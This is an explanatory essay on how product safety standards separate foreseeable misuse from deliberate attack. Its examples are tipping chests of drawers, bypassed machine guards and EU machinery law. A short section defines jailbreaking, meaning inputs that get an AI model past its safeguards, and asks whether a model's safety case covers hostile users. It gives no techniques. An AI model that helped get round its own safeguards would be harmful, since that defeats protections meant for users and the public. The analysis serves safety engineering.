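# Reasonably foreseeable misuse and deliberate attack in product safety standards, and where jailbreaking falls

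## What do product safety standards ask a designer to anticipate?

Expert committees write product safety standards to keep a product's dangers within acceptable limits. There are standards for machinery, medical devices, furniture, toys and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Most cover the use the supplier intends, along with the mistakes and shortcuts that people predictably make. Security engineers and the criminal law have mostly dealt with people who deliberately break a product or turn it against others. That division is harder to maintain for AI models, because the person who defeats a model's safeguards is usually an ordinary customer typing into the product.

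Much of the shared vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it for the committees that draft standards, so products do not comply with it directly, though designers and regulators may use its principles as a reference. The 2014 text is the third edition, and ISO/IEC confirmed it in July 2025.

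### The vocabulary of risk

In Guide 51, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event (an event that can cause harm) occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Guide 51 gives no formula for combining probability and severity.

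Every product carries some risk, so the target is tolerable risk, the level that people accept in a given context, given the current values of society. That level depends partly on cost and on the balance between absolute safety and what a manufacturer can achieve. Drafters need to review it when new technology or knowledge makes an improvement affordable. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. Safety is defined as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, but readers tend to take the word as a promise that nothing can go wrong, so ISO/IEC prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

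Two further definitions determine which behaviour a designer has to consider. Intended use is use in line with the information that comes with the product or, where there is none, with generally understood patterns of usage. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but which "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". This definition covers all types of users, including children, older people and people with disabilities. Whether it also covers deliberate wrongdoing is disputed, and none of the Guide's sixteen defined terms refers to an attacker. Because the test is predictability, ignoring the instructions can count as reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO/IEC acknowledge that it may seem to many suppliers that customers simply use the product wrongly, but they still ask designers to plan for known behaviour.

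### The procedure and the order of measures

Guide 51 sets out five steps:

1. Identify the likely users, including vulnerable consumers, and anyone else whom the product affects.
2. Identify the intended use and assess the reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Identify each hazard, including reasonably foreseeable hazardous situations and events, at every stage from installation to disposal.
4. Estimate the risk to each group of users and evaluate it, which means deciding whether it exceeds the tolerable level.
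5. If it does, reduce the risk until it becomes tolerable.

The assessor repeats the process after each change to the design. Each time, the assessor identifies uses in the second step and hazards in the third. If the assessor leaves out a kind of behaviour in the second step, the hazards it creates won't be identified, and their risks won't be estimated or reduced, unless a later round picks it up.

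A committee can assess a product's known hazards in advance and write the results into a standard for that product. Otherwise, the manufacturer uses a general method to assess the hazards it identifies. ISO/IEC recommend that committees draw on evidence such as accident data, recall histories, studies of human behaviour and the experience of users. They caution that a clean safety record does not necessarily imply a low risk.

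Risk reduction follows a fixed order of priority. Inherently safe design comes first: the designer changes the product itself so that the hazard disappears or the risk shrinks. Guards and protective devices come next, for whatever design cannot reasonably deal with. Information for users comes last. ISO/IEC justify the ranking by how each measure fares in practice. Protection that belongs to the product's own characteristics is likely to go on working, whereas even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated", and users might not follow the information. (The word "violated" shows that the drafters already had in mind people who get round a guard.)

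A designer must not use warnings as a substitute for safe design or guards, because a warning reduces risk only if somebody reads it, understands it and acts on it, and the manufacturer can't control whether they do. If a designer can reasonably remove a trapping point, they must not leave it in place and add a label instead. Instructions are still needed to address the hazards that remain, steer users away from misuse and sometimes explain what to do afterwards, such as when someone has swallowed bleach.

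### A chest of drawers

Falling furniture is a good worked example because the data are unusually complete. They come from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) rule *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2022), which CPSC replaced the following year. CPSC works under its own statute, not Guide 51, but its reasoning fits the five steps closely.

Most chests of drawers are not children's products, and their likely users are adults, but the people they kill are mostly very young. Of 199 children killed in tip-overs between January 2000 and April 2022, 171 were aged three or under.

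A chest of drawers is intended for storing clothes, and the misuse is a child climbing the front of it, often using a drawer as a step. No supplier intends this, and under the industry's voluntary standard the chest already carried a label warning parents not to allow it. The misuse is still readily predictable. Children begin to climb on and off furniture unaided between the ages of one and two. Of the 95 deaths in which no television fell with the chest, CPSC knew what the child had been doing in 49, and in 37 of those the child was climbing.

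The hazard is the weight of the chest, and the hazardous event is its fall. A chest tips about its front feet. Its weight W acts at a distance x behind the feet and holds it upright, while a child on an open drawer presses down with a force F at a distance d in front of the feet. The chest tips over when F × d is greater than W × x. Each full drawer that slides open moves the chest's centre of gravity forward, which reduces x, so less force is needed to tip the chest.

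The harm can be as severe as death, most often from crushing of the child's torso when the furniture falls alone and from a head injury when a television falls with it. US emergency departments treated an average of about 3,800 children a year for these injuries between 2006 and 2021, and Americans had roughly 230 million such units in use in 2021. The probability is therefore about one injured child a year for every 60,000 units, or one for every 4,000 units over the fifteen years an average unit lasts. A small child can rarely get free unaided, so there is little chance of limiting the harm once the chest starts to fall. CPSC judged the risk "unreasonable", its statute's equivalent of "not tolerable".

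The last step, reduction, depends heavily on how a committee pictures the misuse. For the 2019 version of the voluntary standard, the committee anticipated the right misuse, a child climbing on the drawers, but chose a test that represented only a mild version of it. Testers hung a fifty-pound weight on one open drawer of an empty chest, on a hard floor, with the other drawers shut. In real bedrooms the drawers are full, several may be open at once, and the floor is usually carpeted. A climbing child also exerts more force than their own weight. CPSC staff could establish whether the chest met the voluntary standard in 156 non-fatal tip-overs, and in 50 of those it did.

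Congress stepped in with a law of 2022, the STURDY Act. Under it, CPSC could make a voluntary standard mandatory only if the tests covered carpet, loaded drawers, several open drawers and the weight of children up to sixty pounds. The rule now in force, which CPSC's *Clothing Storage Units* summarises, applies to units made after 1 September 2023 and has all three kinds of measure in it:

- **Design.** The chest must stay upright in three tests. One uses open drawers, with a clothing load if more than half the storage volume is extended. Another applies a ten-pound horizontal force at the highest handhold. In the third, a block under the rear legs imitates carpet and a sixty-pound weight hangs from the drawer or door most likely to bring the chest down.
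- **Guards.** Some chests have an interlock, a device that stops several drawers from opening together. It must engage without any action by the owner. Testers may rely on it only if it withstands a thirty-pound force for five seconds, or if opening a second drawer closes the first.
- **Information.** The chest carries warning labels. The manufacturer also packs an anti-tip device for anchoring the chest, which is hardware but protects nobody until the buyer fits it.

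CPSC staff gave the same reason as Guide 51 for putting design first. They found that too few consumers use tip restraints, so the chest has to be stable without one.

Some evidence suggests, however, that information can help. CPSC has run a publicity campaign since 2015 to persuade families to anchor their furniture, and credits it with contributing to a fall of nearly 50 per cent in tip-over injuries and deaths. How much the campaign helped is hard to tell, because heavy box televisions were disappearing from American homes over much of the same period and the mandatory standard arrived towards the end of it.

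### From a general guide to EU law

Guide 51 applies to products through three levels of standards. Basic safety standards contain concepts and requirements for a wide range of products, group standards cover a family of products, and product standards cover a single type. Each specialised standard should keep to its own subject and refer to the broader standards for the rest. For manufacturers, Guide 51 mentions general methods such as ISO 12100 for machinery and ISO 14971 for medical devices. Drafters at every level must consider both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the two phrases appear in standards for fields that otherwise have little in common.

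In the European Union, some of these standards also have limited legal force. The European Commission's *Harmonised standards* defines a harmonised standard as one that a recognised European standards organisation (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) develops at the Commission's request. For medical devices, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in April 2021. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the law, which is called a presumption of conformity. Use of the standard remains voluntary, and a manufacturer may prove compliance by another technical route.

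The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, under the model provision in Decision 768/2008/EC, which ETSI reproduces in a checklist for its drafters. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a note from a German body concerned with occupational safety in standardisation, adds that a standard's publication in the Official Journal does not guarantee that it covers all the legal requirements. If a law requires protection against attack and the harmonised standard deals only with accidents and misuse, a manufacturer who follows the standard in full still has to show by other means that the product resists attack.

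### Safety cases and jailbreaking

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for treating a system as safe when people use it for a particular purpose and in a particular setting (UK Ministry of Defence, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024). The developer or operator writes it for whoever has to approve the system. Its length depends on the system's complexity and level of risk, ranging from a few pages for simple equipment to extensive documentation for a nuclear licence.

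Jailbreaking means writing inputs that get an AI model to produce what its safeguards are meant to withhold, such as an answer it would normally refuse to give. A glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) treats jailbreaking as both an attack and a step towards misuse. It classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", which the system's primary user carries out, and gives enabling misuse as an example of its purpose.

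The choice between those descriptions matters for a safety case, because the argument covers only the conditions it assumes. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that the strength of a safety claim depends on how realistic and credible its assumptions are. The ministry's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* explains that engineers can state an assumption openly in the diagrams they use to set out such arguments, for example by claiming that system A operates safely given a stated condition of system B.

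The stated conditions can also include how people behave. An engineer can show that a chest of drawers stays upright with a sixty-pound child hanging from it, but that test doesn't show that it will stay upright after the owner removes the interlock. The 2019 voluntary standard addressed that removal with a warning label. In jailbreaking, getting past the safeguard is the goal. A sound argument that a model is safe for customers who ask ordinary questions doesn't apply to a customer who is trying to get around its refusals. What a safety case proves depends on what the developer assumes about hostile people, and the rules for different products require very different assumptions.

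## Does deliberate wrongdoing count as reasonably foreseeable misuse?

Read literally, Guide 51's definition covers a good deal of deliberate wrongdoing, because it depends on whether people's behaviour is predictable, not on their motives. But the European standards bodies that have written most explicitly on the point exclude misuse by anyone who knowingly breaks the law.

### The wording in Guide 51

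The definition in the current ISO/IEC edition begins with "use of a product or system". Someone who climbs a chest of drawers is using it, but it is less natural to say that someone who cuts a car's brake hoses is using the car. This is probably the best textual reason to think that the drafters did not have sabotage in mind.

The use must also be "in a way not intended by the supplier". This condition depends only on the supplier's intention, so it covers both a person who misreads the manual and uses the product wrongly and a person who uses it to hurt somebody. Nothing in the definition distinguishes between them.

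Next, the use must be one that "can result" from the behaviour in question, but it doesn't have to be common or even likely. Likelihood matters later, when the assessor estimates the probability of harm.

Finally, the behaviour must be "readily predictable human behaviour". ISO/IEC don't define "readily", but clause 6.2.4 requires drafters to consider unintended uses that are readily predictable from "the collective experience of the end user population". Predictability therefore depends on the whole population of users. A manufacturer can predict that somebody among millions of kitchen knife buyers will stab someone, even though it can't tell which buyer will. Clause 6.2.5, which addresses suppliers who feel that customers use the product wrongly, refers to "predictable, known human behaviour" and makes no exception for malice.

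The two notes to the definition, however, are not about people who fully understand the danger and want to cause harm. One is about children, older people and people with disabilities, and clause 6.2.4 explains that vulnerable consumers often cannot understand the hazard or the risk. The other records that people who work on consumer safety increasingly use "reasonably foreseeable use" to cover both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the broader term implies less blame than "misuse" does.

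The Guide never mentions attack, sabotage or malice. It comes closest when it remarks that guards can be "violated". The evidence it recommends to committees is also about accidents, and it doesn't suggest crime figures. The wording of the definition supports a broad reading, but almost everything around it suggests that ISO/IEC were thinking about accidents and vulnerable people.

### How the definition changed between 1990 and 2014

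The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), used a narrower test. Misuse was reasonably foreseeable if it might happen because of "common human behaviour", or because such behaviour combined with a design feature that "induced" the misuse. For example, an open drawer at the height of a toddler's knee can induce a toddler to use it as a step. On this view, the supplier is responsible for the misuse partly because the design encouraged it.

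The 1990 definition covered unintended purposes as well as unintended conditions, so using a product for something else entirely could count. But it excluded most crime. Stabbing someone with a bread knife, for example, is not common human behaviour, and the knife's design does little to induce it.

In the 1999 second edition, ISO/IEC dropped the reference to design and replaced "common" with "readily predictable". Rare behaviour can be predictable, so this widened the definition considerably. A supplier could no longer object that few people behave that way, or that its design had not encouraged them. The drafters probably did not mean to include criminals. The foreword describes only a technical revision, and the groups the procedure mentions are older people, people with special needs and young children who might come into contact with the product.

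The third edition, in 2014, changed "may result" to "can result", probably for style, since ISO's drafters reserve "may" for permission. It also added the two notes. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO and IEC Publish Revised Guidance Document* (2014) drew attention to the new emphasis on vulnerable consumers. The edition's foreword lists eight main changes, none of which concerns deliberate wrongdoing.

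The Guide has addressed one kind of deliberate act, disabling safeguards, from the start. In 1990, ISO/IEC advised committees that where design and protective equipment could not deal with a hazard, the standard should provide for warnings, including warnings about the risks people run when they make "protective means ineffective". ISO/IEC evidently expected some users to do this, and by 2014 that expectation had become one of the reasons for putting design first.

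### The European guidance of 2021

The clearest official position on bad faith began with a discussion between the EU regulator and standards committees about what reasonably foreseeable misuse meant for products that expose people to electromagnetic fields. At a webinar held by CENELEC (2021), Jos Remy of Philips said they had found that laws and standards used different terms, that people read the same terms differently, and that disputes with regulators were increasing.

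CENELEC's technical report *Reasonably Foreseeable Use Conditions when referring to EMF Exposure Assessment* (2021) describes reasonably foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour that the manufacturer can anticipate. If a customer who has never opened the manual uses a device in a way the manual rules out, CENELEC classes this as reasonably foreseeable misuse and leaves it out of the exposure assessment, however predictable it may be. Unpredictable or unlawful behaviour goes into a separate category, "unreasonable misuse". CENELEC limited the report to exposure assessment. Ignoring customers who don't read the manual would be hard to reconcile with Guide 51 in product safety more generally.

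Four weeks later, in August 2021, the technical boards of the European organisations CEN and CENELEC approved *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), guidance for all products drafted by a joint working group under Remy. It is more generous to customers who ignore instructions, but it still requires their behaviour to be lawful. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that goes against the manufacturer's information and could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behavior". The explanation adds that the user acts in good faith. Such misuse may be intentional, provided the user doesn't intend to do anything unlawful, so a deliberate shortcut can still be the designer's concern.

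CEN and CENELEC call all other misuse "abuse". The term covers use that the manufacturer could not reasonably have anticipated, and use where the user is "fully aware that it is unlawful". They describe abuse as use in bad faith by "the user, or any other party", and compare it with abnormal use, a term from the usability standard for medical devices. Standards writers and manufacturers do not need to take abuse into account during product development, except in some areas. Security is the only example CEN and CENELEC give.

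The categories don't suit every case. An innocent use that nobody could have foreseen counts as abuse, although the person did nothing in bad faith. Unknowingly breaking a law is harder to classify. It doesn't meet the main wording for foreseeable misuse, which requires lawful behaviour, but it isn't abuse either if the manufacturer could have anticipated it, because the person isn't "fully aware". Under the passage on good faith, it would probably count as foreseeable misuse.

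These unresolved points matter less than they would in a law, because the guidance isn't binding. CEN and CENELEC wrote it mainly for standardisation experts, set no product requirements in it, and state that it isn't intended as a mandatory guide. They deliberately offer "common understandings" and leave definitions to the committees for each kind of product. Each committee also decides whether its standard should cover reasonably foreseeable misuse at all, taking into account the applicable EU laws. Guide 51 is stricter, since standards drafters who follow it "shall" consider such misuse. The German occupational safety body KAN also thinks standards should cover it, as its *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* explains for machinery.

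CEN and CENELEC suggested that their text might be useful input if ISO and IEC revised Guide 51. ISO and IEC put the Guide under periodic review in October 2024, but the 2014 edition remains the published one, so the international definition still contains neither "lawful" nor "good faith". IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026), which covers people and machines that work together, relies on the 2014 edition and refers readers to a different guide for the safety effects of a cyberattack.

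### Abuse with a product and attack on a product

CEN and CENELEC use the word "abuse" for two different things. In abuse with a product, someone harms another person with a product that is working as designed, for example by stabbing them with a knife or driving a car into a crowd. In an attack on a product, someone compromises the product itself, for example by poisoning a medicine or cutting a brake hose, and the victim is often the user.

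Attacking a product and using it to do harm require different countermeasures. Locks and tamper-evident seals protect the product from interference, but they don't stop an owner from doing harm with a product that works properly. To make that harder, the designer has to restrict what the product can do or who can get it, which also restricts honest customers. The two can also occur together. Someone who takes over a car's steering by radio has attacked the car, and may then use it as a weapon.

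The security exception in the 2021 guidance fits attacks on a product much better than it fits the use of a product to harm someone. Security engineers usually protect a product from adversaries. When a man stabs somebody with his own kitchen knife, nobody has compromised the knife, so a security standard would have nothing to protect. If the committee responsible for knives excludes stabbing as abuse, no other committee is likely to cover it.

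An owner who disables a safeguard falls between misuse and deliberate attack. The owner interferes with the product, as an attacker does, but usually for convenience and without wanting to hurt anyone. At the same CENELEC webinar, Giovanni Cassinelli, secretary of one of its technical committees, listed the "possibility of circumventing" protective measures among the factors a standard should take into account. So excluding abuse did not settle how CENELEC's committees treat circumvention.

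### Five tests that give different answers

People who argue about foreseeable misuse are often applying different tests. At least five are in circulation:

- Predictability: could the designer readily foresee that some people would do this?
- Intention: did the person depart from the intended use by accident or ignorance, or knowingly?
- Good faith: did the person act lawfully, or at least without meaning to break the law?
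- Who acts: was it a user of the product or an outsider?
- Control: can the designer reasonably do anything to reduce the risk?

Guide 51 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse by predictability alone. The designer considers risk control only at the end of the procedure, when choosing protective measures, whereas the medical-device term "abnormal use" makes risk control part of deciding which behaviour counts. CEN and CENELEC combine predictability with good faith.

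The table applies each test by itself to four physical examples. "In" means that the designer would have to consider the act.

| Test | A toddler climbs a chest of drawers | A worker ties back a machine's guard to save time | A buyer stabs someone with a kitchen knife | A stranger poisons medicine on a shop shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | In | In | In | In |
| Intention | In | Out | Out | Out |
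| Good faith | In | Disputed | Out | Out |
| Who acts | In | In | In | Out |
| Control | In: a more stable chest | In: a guard that is harder to defeat | Mostly out: a rounded tip helps a little | In: a tamper-evident seal |

All four acts are predictable, at least now. In 1982 somebody put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. After that, manufacturers could no longer argue, as they might have before, that nobody could have expected such an act. Before the end of the year, the US Food and Drug Administration required tamper-resistant packaging for most medicines sold without prescription.

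The intention test excludes deliberate misuse, so only the toddler's misuse counts as reasonably foreseeable. That is too narrow for most purposes, because it leaves out the worker's shortcut, which a designer can predict and plan for. CEN and CENELEC avoid this mistake by allowing that foreseeable misuse may be intentional.

The worker who ties back the guard is the difficult case for the good-faith test. The worker does it to get the job done and may well be the only person at risk. But under the EU's framework directive on health and safety at work (89/391/EEC), workers must not arbitrarily disconnect or remove safety devices. A worker who has learned this rule in training and ties back the guard anyway is fully aware of acting unlawfully. That would be abuse under the wording of the 2021 guidance, but the guidance's explanation in terms of good and bad faith could easily lead to the opposite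 answer.

A test based on who acts excludes only the poisoner, yet the poisoner is the wrongdoer against whom a cheap packaging change is most effective. The control test instead includes the poisoning and mostly excludes the stabbing, because a knife that cannot pierce flesh is not much use for preparing meat. A designer therefore learns very little about whether design can help from knowing that the wrongdoer is an outsider.

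### Is good faith a sensible limit?

The main argument for a good-faith test is that it limits the designer's duty. Almost any solid object can be used to injure someone, and in a large enough population somebody will use it that way. If predictability were the whole test, a ladder manufacturer would have to consider how burglars might use its ladders. Most people hold the burglar responsible, and since tolerable risk depends on the current values of society, a committee has some reason to do the same. Extra protection would also make the product more expensive or less useful for honest customers. And a committee of furniture engineers knows about stability and can get accident data, but it is not well placed to study crime.

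However, some of the most predictable behaviour is unlawful. Drivers who speed generally know that they are breaking the law. If the 2021 wording were applied to cars, these drivers would count as abusers whom the manufacturer may ignore, but it is hard to imagine anyone designing brakes or seat belts on that basis.

Lawfulness is also an awkward criterion for an international standard because laws differ between countries. The same use of the same product could be foreseeable misuse in one country and abuse in another. Legislatures usually ban a dangerous practice because people engage in it. Under a strict lawfulness test, the ban would reduce the manufacturer's duty to design against the practice just when there was official evidence that it happens. And the person who gets hurt is often someone other than the wrongdoer. If a worker removes a machine's guard, the next worker on the shift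 faces the same danger whatever the first one intended.

Defenders of the guidance can point out that CEN and CENELEC say only that manufacturers need not consider abuse, so a careful manufacturer still can. A standards committee must also look at the EU laws that apply to its products, and if a law requires protection against a particular kind of wrongdoing, a non-binding document doesn't remove that requirement. But this leaves it to the legislature to require protection, and a new kind of abuse will normally have victims before there is a law about it.

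Much of the disagreement is about when to apply the limit. A committee could include every readily predictable act in the second step of Guide 51's procedure, where the assessor identifies uses, and consider cost, control and the responsibility of others when it decides which risks are tolerable. For the kitchen knife, the result would often be the same as under a good-faith test. The assessor would record that some buyers stab people, consider rounded tips, and perhaps decide that society accepts the remaining risk. But the reasons would be in writing, and the committee would have to review them when a better or cheaper measure appeared. If the assessor excludes bad faith at the start, the committee has no reason to look for measures like the tamper-evident seal.

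That seems the better approach for acts like the four in the table, though it takes more work. It helps less against a determined adversary. A poisoner can inspect the seal and try to find a way round it, which a toddler does not do with a chest of drawers, so figures from past incidents may be a poor guide to how often the next attack will succeed.

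## Where do machinery rules draw the line?

Under machinery rules, designers must consider an operator who bypasses a guard to work faster, even if the operator knows that the employer or the law forbids it. The good-faith test leaves this case in dispute. Sabotage by an outsider has been a matter for the police rather than the designer. From 20 January 2027, a new EU regulation will also make manufacturers responsible for protecting machines against some of these attacks, but it does this through separate requirements and does not change the definition of misuse.

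### The operator who bypasses a guard

ISO 12100 is the general standard for machine designers, and its current edition dates from 2010. It follows much the same steps as Guide 51 and lists behaviour a designer should expect, including carelessness, taking the easiest way to finish a task, and giving in to pressure to keep the machine running. Clause 5.5.3.6 extends this to safeguards by requiring designers, when they estimate a risk, to consider whether people can defeat a protective measure and whether they have an incentive to do so. People have an incentive if, for example, the measure slows production, is awkward to use or seems unsuitable for its purpose.

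Bypassing a guard can greatly increase the estimated risk. Suppose a guard prevents 95 per cent of the injuries a machine would otherwise cause. If it is always in place, 5 per cent of the original risk remains. If operators bypass it for a quarter of the time they spend at the machine, the remaining risk is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.05), or about 29 per cent. A more effective guard would barely help, because even a perfect one would leave 25 per cent. The designer reduces the risk far more by giving operators less reason to bypass the guard.

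ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks, turns this into a procedure. An interlock is a switch or sensor that stops the machine when somebody opens a guard. In outline, the designer works through four steps:

1. Fit the interlock properly, so that it does not work loose or fail too easily.
2. List the tasks people perform at the machine, including setting up, clearing jams and cleaning. For each one, ask whether they can do it with the guard working, and whether it would be quicker, easier or more precise without the guard.
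3. Where there is a motive to defeat the interlock, remove it by changing the design or adding a safe operating mode for that task.
4. If a motive remains, make defeat harder. The designer can put the switch out of reach, use a coded part that a piece of metal cannot imitate, fix the parts permanently, or have the control system check that the switch is behaving plausibly.

The standard limits how much ingenuity the designer has to anticipate. It covers defeat by hand or with readily available objects, such as tape, wire, coins, ordinary tools and spare parts for the interlock itself. The limit is on the means used, regardless of the operator's motive. The same countermeasure stops an operator from tying back a switch with wire, whether they do it to meet a production target or out of spite.

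*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a version of the second step for machines already in factories. Assessors rate each incentive as slight or significant. If two machines have the same number of incentives, the one with more incentives rated significant takes priority. The suggested remedies include special control modes and hold-to-run devices, which let the machine move only while the operator keeps a control pressed.

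The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, also requires that guards and protective devices "not be easy to by-pass or render non-operational". They must allow essential work such as changing tools, if possible without anyone having to remove the guard. Fixed guards should, where possible, be unable to stay in place without their fastenings, so that a worker can't prop one up without its screws to make it look attached.

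Some tasks require the machine to run with a guard open. For these, the operator must select a mode that disables all other modes, allows dangerous movement only while someone holds a control, and keeps the machine in reduced-risk conditions. The mode must also prevent anyone from triggering a dangerous movement by acting on the machine's sensors. If the designer can't meet all these conditions together, other protective measures must make the work area safe.

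The Regulation also requires designers to prevent "abnormal use" if it would create a risk. The term has almost the opposite effect in the usability standard for medical devices, where it means behaviour that interface design cannot reasonably control.

### How often do workers bypass safeguards?

The best-known figures on how often workers disable protective devices come from Germany's accident insurers. Accident studies had suggested that the practice was common, but nobody had a reliable estimate of how common or knew why workers did it. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) investigated both questions in metalworking firms in 2004 and 2005, drawing on the views of about 1,000 occupational safety experts. According to DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, the experts' answers implied that at least 37 per cent of stationary industrial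 machines had protective devices bypassed, permanently or temporarily.

The 37 per cent figure summarises expert opinion. The questionnaire, which DGUV published with the report, asked what percentage of protective devices respondents believed workers had bypassed, permanently and temporarily. The figure probably describes devices better than whole machines, since one machine can have several. A factory inspector should be able to tell whether bypassing is rare or common, but may easily be wrong by ten percentage points. An expert who investigates accidents may also see an unusually bad selection of machines.

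The explanations are more useful to a designer than the percentage. Workers bypassed devices during set-up, troubleshooting and changeovers as well as in automatic operation. An important reason was that they could not see the work well. Some maintenance tasks were impossible with the device working, and the problem occurred on modern machines too. Most of these are design faults in the safeguard, which the designer can correct.

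IFA, the insurers' research institute, ran a follow-up survey between late 2019 and the summer of 2022. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that the 840 safety specialists who took part estimated that bypassing affected more than a quarter of machines and caused about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. This share is lower than in the first study, but the two figures do not show a trend, because the first study covered metalworking and the second drew on specialists from all industries. The lower share may still reflect better machines, since the law and the standards had paid more attention to bypassing in the meantime.

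IFA's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* adds that supervisors tolerated bypassing more often than the institute had expected. Where management tolerated it, respondents also reported more bypassing and more accidents. The same people answered all the questions, so a specialist with a low opinion of a firm may have rated it poorly on every one. Even so, widespread tolerance counts against treating the operator as a lone wrongdoer. Whether the operator acted in good faith tells the designer very little if a supervisor knows about the wire on the switch and says nothing.

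Both surveys leave little doubt that bypassing is "readily predictable" in the sense of Guide 51. Even if the actual share were half the experts' estimate, a manufacturer could still predict bypassing.

### The outsider in the 2018 guidance

ISO's machinery safety committee treated outsiders differently in *Safety of machinery* (2018), a technical report (ISO/TR 22100-4). The report gives manufacturers guidance on attacks through a machine's IT systems that could endanger people. It leaves out the physical bypassing of safeguards, which ISO 12100 and ISO 14119 still cover.

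Clause 4 contrasts the two fields, and the table below paraphrases the comparison.

| | Machinery safety | IT security |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Preventing accidents, injuries and damage to health | Keeping systems and data available, intact and confidential |
| Risks and measures | Obvious to those concerned | Not obvious, and not shared with the machine's user |
| Change over time | Rather static: intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | A moving target: deliberate manipulation and criminal intent |
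| Who reduces the risk | Mainly the manufacturer, before first use | Manufacturer, integrator, user and service provider, throughout the machine's life |

Clause 5 explains why attacks on a machine's IT are "not considered as reasonably foreseeable misuse". Safety legislation and ISO 12100 cover intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Sabotage and spying are in effect criminal acts, so in ISO's view they fall outside safety legislation, and therefore outside the standards that support it.

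ISO's inference that attacks fall outside safety legislation because they are criminal is weak. ISO cites the 2006 Machinery Directive as an example of such legislation, quoting passages that limit the manufacturer's duties to foreseeable purposes and to conditions the manufacturer foresees or "foreseeable abnormal situations". None of these passages mentions crime. An operator who bypasses a guard may also be breaking the law, and ISO 12100 covers that operator. The table gives a better reason for treating attacks separately. A designer can make a reasonably complete list of the shortcuts operators take, but attackers may find a new method years after the machine has left the factory, when the manufacturer no longer controls how the customer connects it.

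Although attack is excluded from misuse, ISO still advises manufacturers to consider attacks that could affect safety. Under clause 6, they should first complete the ordinary safety assessment and choose protective measures, then examine the result for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Remedies for those weaknesses follow the usual order of design, protective measures and information for users.

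Much of the practical advice is that manufacturers should consider whether the machine has to be online at all, whether it has to be online all the time, and whether a read-only link would be enough. ISO considers a machine not vulnerable to such attacks if it has no direct or indirect interface to outside IT systems.

The report is less convincing when it sorts threats by motive. It rates the safety relevance of an attack meant to create a hazard for the machine or people as "unlikely but possible", and that of an attack meant to damage infrastructure or people, such as a terrorist act, as "likely". An attack intended to endanger people is surely relevant to safety by definition. The rating seems to combine how often anyone will attempt such an attack with how much it would matter if it succeeded.

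IEC's technical specification TS 63074, published in 2023, covers the narrower question of how attacks can affect a machine's safety-related control system. It applies the relevant parts of IEC 62443, the main series of standards on industrial security, to keeping the safety functions working. Like ISO's report, it is guidance for people who have already decided to consider attackers, and neither document requires manufacturers to do so.

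### What the new Regulation requires

ISO based its exclusion on "current safety legislation", which has since changed. The 2006 Directive required control systems to withstand external influences but did not mention malice. Section 1.2.1(a) of Annex III to the new Regulation refers to "intended and unintended external influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. An attack therefore no longer falls outside machinery law just because it is criminal.

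The duty applies only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", and it covers only reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. The European Union does not define "third parties" or specify what makes a malicious attempt foreseeable. A competitor or a criminal gang is clearly a third party. An employee of the factory that bought the machine is harder to classify, because the employee is an outsider to the manufacturer but not to the factory.

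Section 1.1.9, on "protection against corruption" (unwanted changes to software or data), is wider in some respects. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the Regulation's safety requirements and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". Hardware that gives access to critical software needs the same protection. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not.

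Section 1.1.9 does not mention third parties or include a foreseeability test. It is limited by the word "adequately" and by its restriction to items that are critical for compliance. It therefore covers an employee who deliberately alters a safety setting, even if a court decided that employees are not third parties under section 1.2.1.

The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse has hardly changed since 2006. The only addition is a reference to "related products", such as safety components and lifting accessories. Like Guide 51's, the definition depends on readily predictable behaviour, but the instructions for use determine what counts as intended. Under the general rule on risk assessment, manufacturers must still set a machine's limits by its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The law now covers attack separately, with its own foreseeability limit.

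A machine's instructions must take foreseeable misuse into account, but that rule doesn't extend to attacks. When the European Commission decides which categories of machine need stricter conformity procedures, the listed criteria cover hazards and past harm from intended use and foreseeable misuse, though the Commission must also consider other relevant information. The new duties concern control systems, software, data and the hardware that connects to them. They give the manufacturer no new duty to guard against an intruder who loosens the bolts on a press, though some other requirement might help.

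The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but a corrigendum moved the date, as IBF Solutions, a CE marking consultancy, has noted, and the consolidated text of 29 May 2026 gives the later date. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the machinery rules, mainly to have the Commission add requirements for high-risk AI systems by August 2028. The amendment did not change the date, the definition of misuse or the two sections on attack. Member States can't block further sales of machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market under the old Directive before January 2027, so factories will be running machines designed under the earlier rules for many years.

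### The standards that should support it

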